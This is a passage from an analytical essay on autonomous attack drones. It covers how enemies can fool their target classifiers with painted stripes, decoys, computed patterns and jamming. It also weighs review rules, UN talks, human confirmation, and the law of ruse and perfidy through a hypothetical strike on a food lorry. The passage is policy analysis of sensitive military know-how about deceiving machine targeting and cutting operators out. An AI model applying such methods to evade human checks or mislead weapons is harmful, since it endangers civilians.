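If developers retrain a classifier every Monday, reviewers can learn little about its current accuracy from a test run the previous month. They can still approve the parts of the drone that retraining doesn't change, such as the limit on the search area, the operator's controls and the way the drone shuts itself down. They can also approve a procedure for updates, with a fixed test that every new model must pass and a named officer who can reject the model.

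Repeating a full field test every week would be hard. To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly selects fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, testers need 299 independent passes without an error, because

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%

That is 43 passes a day. Testers can run recorded video through a new model much faster, but recordings made before a scene changes cannot show how the model performs in the new scene. If developers see the results each week, they will also gradually fit the model to those recordings.

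The directive partly addresses changes to a weapon after its first operational tests. Such changes must be tested to confirm that they have not weakened its critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The three senior officials who conduct this review can't repeat it every week, so they would have to approve a range of changes in advance.

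The text requires a new senior review when a weapon is modified, but an enemy can change the scene while the weapon stays the same. An old model facing newly painted objects may well be more dangerous than an updated one. If somebody noticed the change, the monitoring rules would call for more tests, but the text does not clearly require the three officials to review the weapon again.

### Talks at the United Nations

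States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, but they have not agreed on binding rules. In 2019 the treaty's parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing". The principle classes these safeguards as cybersecurity, a term that fits false data sent into a computer much better than stripes put on a truck to deceive the weapon. In 2023 the treaty's group of governmental experts listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to keep the weapons within the law.

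The UN's New Agenda for Peace, also from 2023, aimed for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that states had not achieved its core goals, partly because they disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. The experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025 and were due to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one state can block negotiations. Even a decision to negotiate would not quickly affect the war in Ukraine, because a new protocol binds only the states that later accept it.

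The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) points out that a system can be predictable until an opponent attacks it. If "predictable" means predictable against any enemy trick, the ban would cover almost every weapon that relies on a learned classifier. If it means predictable in ordinary tests, a weapon could pass and still strike whatever the enemy had disguised as a target. States would have to agree on a meaning before they could apply the ban to a particular weapon.

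### The argument for a human fail-safe

Amoroso and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks strengthen the case for human control. An attacker can cause a classifier to make errors that no person would, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich or a turtle for a rifle. The law protects a school bus in normal use, so such an error could be catastrophic in war. Developers have no fix for the underlying weakness, so a person who looks at the scene before each attack can serve as a fail-safe.

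They also respond to the prediction that autonomous weapons will one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A better average, they reply, would not exclude disastrous errors in situations outside the software's assumptions. An enemy who can create those situations makes the average itself unreliable. Suppose, with invented rates, that software wrongly selects 1% of ordinary civilian vehicles and 50% of those the enemy has marked, while a person makes errors of 3% and 5%. If q is the share of vehicles with markings, both make equally many errors when

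1 × (1 − q) + 50q = 3 × (1 − q) + 5q

which gives q ≈ 4%. The software is the better judge on an ordinary road. Once the enemy has marked one civilian vehicle in twenty, the person is.

The claim that no repair exists was fair in 2022 and is still mostly true. Adversarial training has improved since, but nobody has shown a general defence against painted patterns. The argument also doesn't depend on computed patterns, which no army is known to have used. Marines fooled software by somersaulting, and stripes painted on trucks quite possibly fooled it too, though neither method would fool a person watching.

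### Three replies

The operator who checks the software can also be deceived. If a marking fools the software every time, the weapon's error rate equals the operator's. That rate should be near zero for a bus with a faint computed pattern on it, because the operator sees a bus, but it may be as high as the software's for a good inflatable tank. A human check therefore helps most when people and software make different errors. It helps little against decoys, though a strike on an empty decoy usually wastes a weapon and kills nobody.

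Amoroso and colleagues concede that an attacker can still corrupt the advice of software that only advises a person. They cite an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a photograph of a truck. The classifier still labelled it correctly, but the program that was supposed to explain the label pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on the explanation instead of the picture would have learned nothing useful about the truck.

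A human check can also be too quick to be of much use. If a Hornet operator has 12 seconds to judge one marked truck, four drones marking vehicles at once leave three seconds for each. The directive calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand but sets no minimum time for a decision. Such short checks are a reason not to call a click "human control". They aren't a reason to remove the operator, since an army could allow more time by limiting the number of drones per operator or making a drone circle until someone has looked properly.

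Jamming is the hardest problem because, if an operator must confirm every target, an enemy can stop the attack by cutting the link. If 40 of 100 drones priced at $6,000 each lose contact before confirmation and crash, the remaining 60 attacks cost $10,000 each instead of $6,000. An army short of drones will be tempted to let the drones that lose contact continue alone. But the enemy could then jam the link to remove the operator's check and show the drone a false target.

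One compromise is to let a drone that has lost its link continue only towards a target the operator has already confirmed. The tracker can still switch to another object in the last seconds, but the drone no longer searches for targets by itself. Fibre-optic cables keep the operator connected despite jamming, but they reduce the drone's range. Jamming therefore makes human confirmation harder to maintain, and how much an army will give up to keep it depends on how many civilians are nearby.

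### Stripes on a food lorry

In a hypothetical case with RAND's two sides, Blue's drones hunt Red's supply trucks along a public road. Red has painted its trucks with zebra stripes, and Blue has retrained its software to look for stripes on truck-shaped vehicles. On an ordinary day the software selects 20 military trucks and one civilian truck, so 95% of its selections are right, and Blue's reviewers approve the software.

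Red examines a captured drone and learns about the stripes. Overnight its soldiers paint the same pattern on 20 civilian lorries that deliver food. The next day the software selects 41 vehicles, of which only 20 are military. Its precision has fallen from 95% to 49%, though the software has not changed. Red also jams the video link, and Blue has programmed its drones to continue alone if they lose contact. One of them hits a food lorry and kills the driver and a passenger.

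Red used a lawful ruse when it painted its own trucks. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I names camouflage and decoys as examples of such ruses. Perfidy, by contrast, means making an enemy believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. The protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way, for instance by feigning to be a civilian and then opening fire.

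The food lorries fit neither description well. Red made protected objects look military, rather than the reverse, so the definition of perfidy doesn't cover what it did. But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule of war, and this one does. Parties to the protocol must take constant care to spare civilians and may not use them to shield military operations. Red exposed the drivers to attack to make its own trucks safer. If Red wanted the drivers killed, perhaps to turn Blue's allies against the drones as Gallego feared, a prosecutor could argue that it attacked the civilians with Blue's weapon. No settled case law covers that situation.

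Red's violation does not excuse Blue, because under Article 51 one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Blue's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it could have done. Blue knew that civilians used the road and that its software relied on a pattern anyone could copy, and it chose to let drones attack without a link. Those facts suggest that Blue did not take every feasible precaution, even if nobody in its army had thought of this trick.

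Knowledge matters even more for individuals, because the main war crimes require intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly believed that the lorry was military would not normally be guilty of one. A commander who hears that Red is painting food lorries, and launches the same drones under the same rules the next day, has a much weaker excuse. Blue's carelessness does not reduce Red's guilt.

A slower change of scene can also make it unclear who is responsible for an attack, and Red could cause one just by driving away. Just Security describes a commander who approves a swarm's attack on a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for single tanks and break the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the original approval makes the commander responsible.

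### When the audience for a false sign is a machine

Suppose Red instead paints a red cross on an ammunition truck so that drones will not attack it. The protocol forbids misuse of the emblem for any purpose. The misuse is also prohibited perfidy if Red uses the false protection to kill, injure or capture an adversary. It should make no difference that a camera detected the cross first, because Blue's commanders programmed the drone not to attack anything marked with the emblem and relied on Red to use it honestly.

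A computed pattern is harder to classify legally than a painted cross. It might make the software label a tank "ambulance" while any person still sees a tank. The definition of perfidy refers to the "confidence of an adversary", and Red has not invited any person's confidence, so one lawyer could call the pattern lawful camouflage. Another could reply that Blue has delegated the recognition of ambulances to the software, so Red betrays the same trust as it would with a painted cross. The second reading protects real ambulances better. If armies can lawfully obtain the label "ambulance" for their tanks, their enemies will stop programming drones to spare vehicles with that label.

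### Conditions for use

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, and limiting the rest. These proposals differ in how much they still protect civilians once an enemy has deceived the classifier.

| Condition | Protection after a deception | What the enemy can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Small area and short time | Fewer civilians come within reach | Wait, or move among civilians |
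| Limited target types | The weapon spares whole categories, such as people on foot | Use the spared categories |
| Abort rule | The weapon breaks off when it loses its link or meets something unfamiliar | Jam the link, or make trucks look unfamiliar |
| Human confirmation | A person catches errors that are visible on the screen | Jam the link, use good decoys, or flood the operator with false reports |
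| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Software never decides alone to attack a person | Ignore the ban |

Unlike the other conditions, limits on area and time don't depend on recognising anything. Suppose a drone passes ten civilian vehicles in a short search and 600 in a long one, and wrongly selects each with a probability of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong selection is 1% in the short search and 45% in the long one. If an enemy's markings raise the probability to 5% per vehicle, the chances become 40% and almost 100%. Keeping the search short therefore greatly reduces the risk from ordinary errors, but the 40% risk when a deception succeeds is still far too high, so a drone on a public road would need a second safeguard.

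Limits on target types are easiest to defend where few civilians are at risk. Amoroso and colleagues write that purely defensive systems against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are not considered problematic and can protect inhabited areas because they react faster than people. Weapons that target people are at the other extreme, because models trained on images from cheap cameras are bad at telling soldiers from civilians. But a ban on targeting people would not have saved the driver of the food lorry, because weapons could still target trucks.

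Human confirmation is also only as firm as the policy that requires it. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, though Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Azov unit that flies Hornets also reserves that decision for the operator as a matter of policy. An army can quickly change such a policy without altering the drone, so inspecting the drone would not reveal the change.

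This makes any treaty hard to verify, as Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge. They favour a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on such weapons. Each weapon would automatically record every attack and the operator's part in it, and an international body could demand the record if it suspected a violation. After the strike on the food lorry, the record could show what input the software received and whether anyone confirmed the target. But the drone would have to transmit the record before impact, and Blue's drone had lost its link. Blue could at least keep a record of the software version and the orders it gave before launch.

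Opponents of strict limits worry about enemies who accept no limits. In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This claim has some support, since Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. An army that waits for confirmation may lose trucks, ground and soldiers to one that does not. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places responsibility for AI with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The memorandum also rules out letting suppliers switch a system off. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had already clashed with Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models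 in fully autonomous weapons.

Supporters of limits can answer that a weapon without an operator is also easier to fool, so the first army to remove the operator gains speed but gives its enemy a new way to waste its drones. Whether removing the operator is worthwhile depends on where the drones are used. On a front-line road with no civilian traffic, a deceived drone mostly costs its owner $6,000, and limits on area and time may be enough. On a public road 200 km behind the front, where an enemy can paint food lorries overnight, the case for requiring a person to confirm each target is much stronger, even if jamming then wastes many of the drones.
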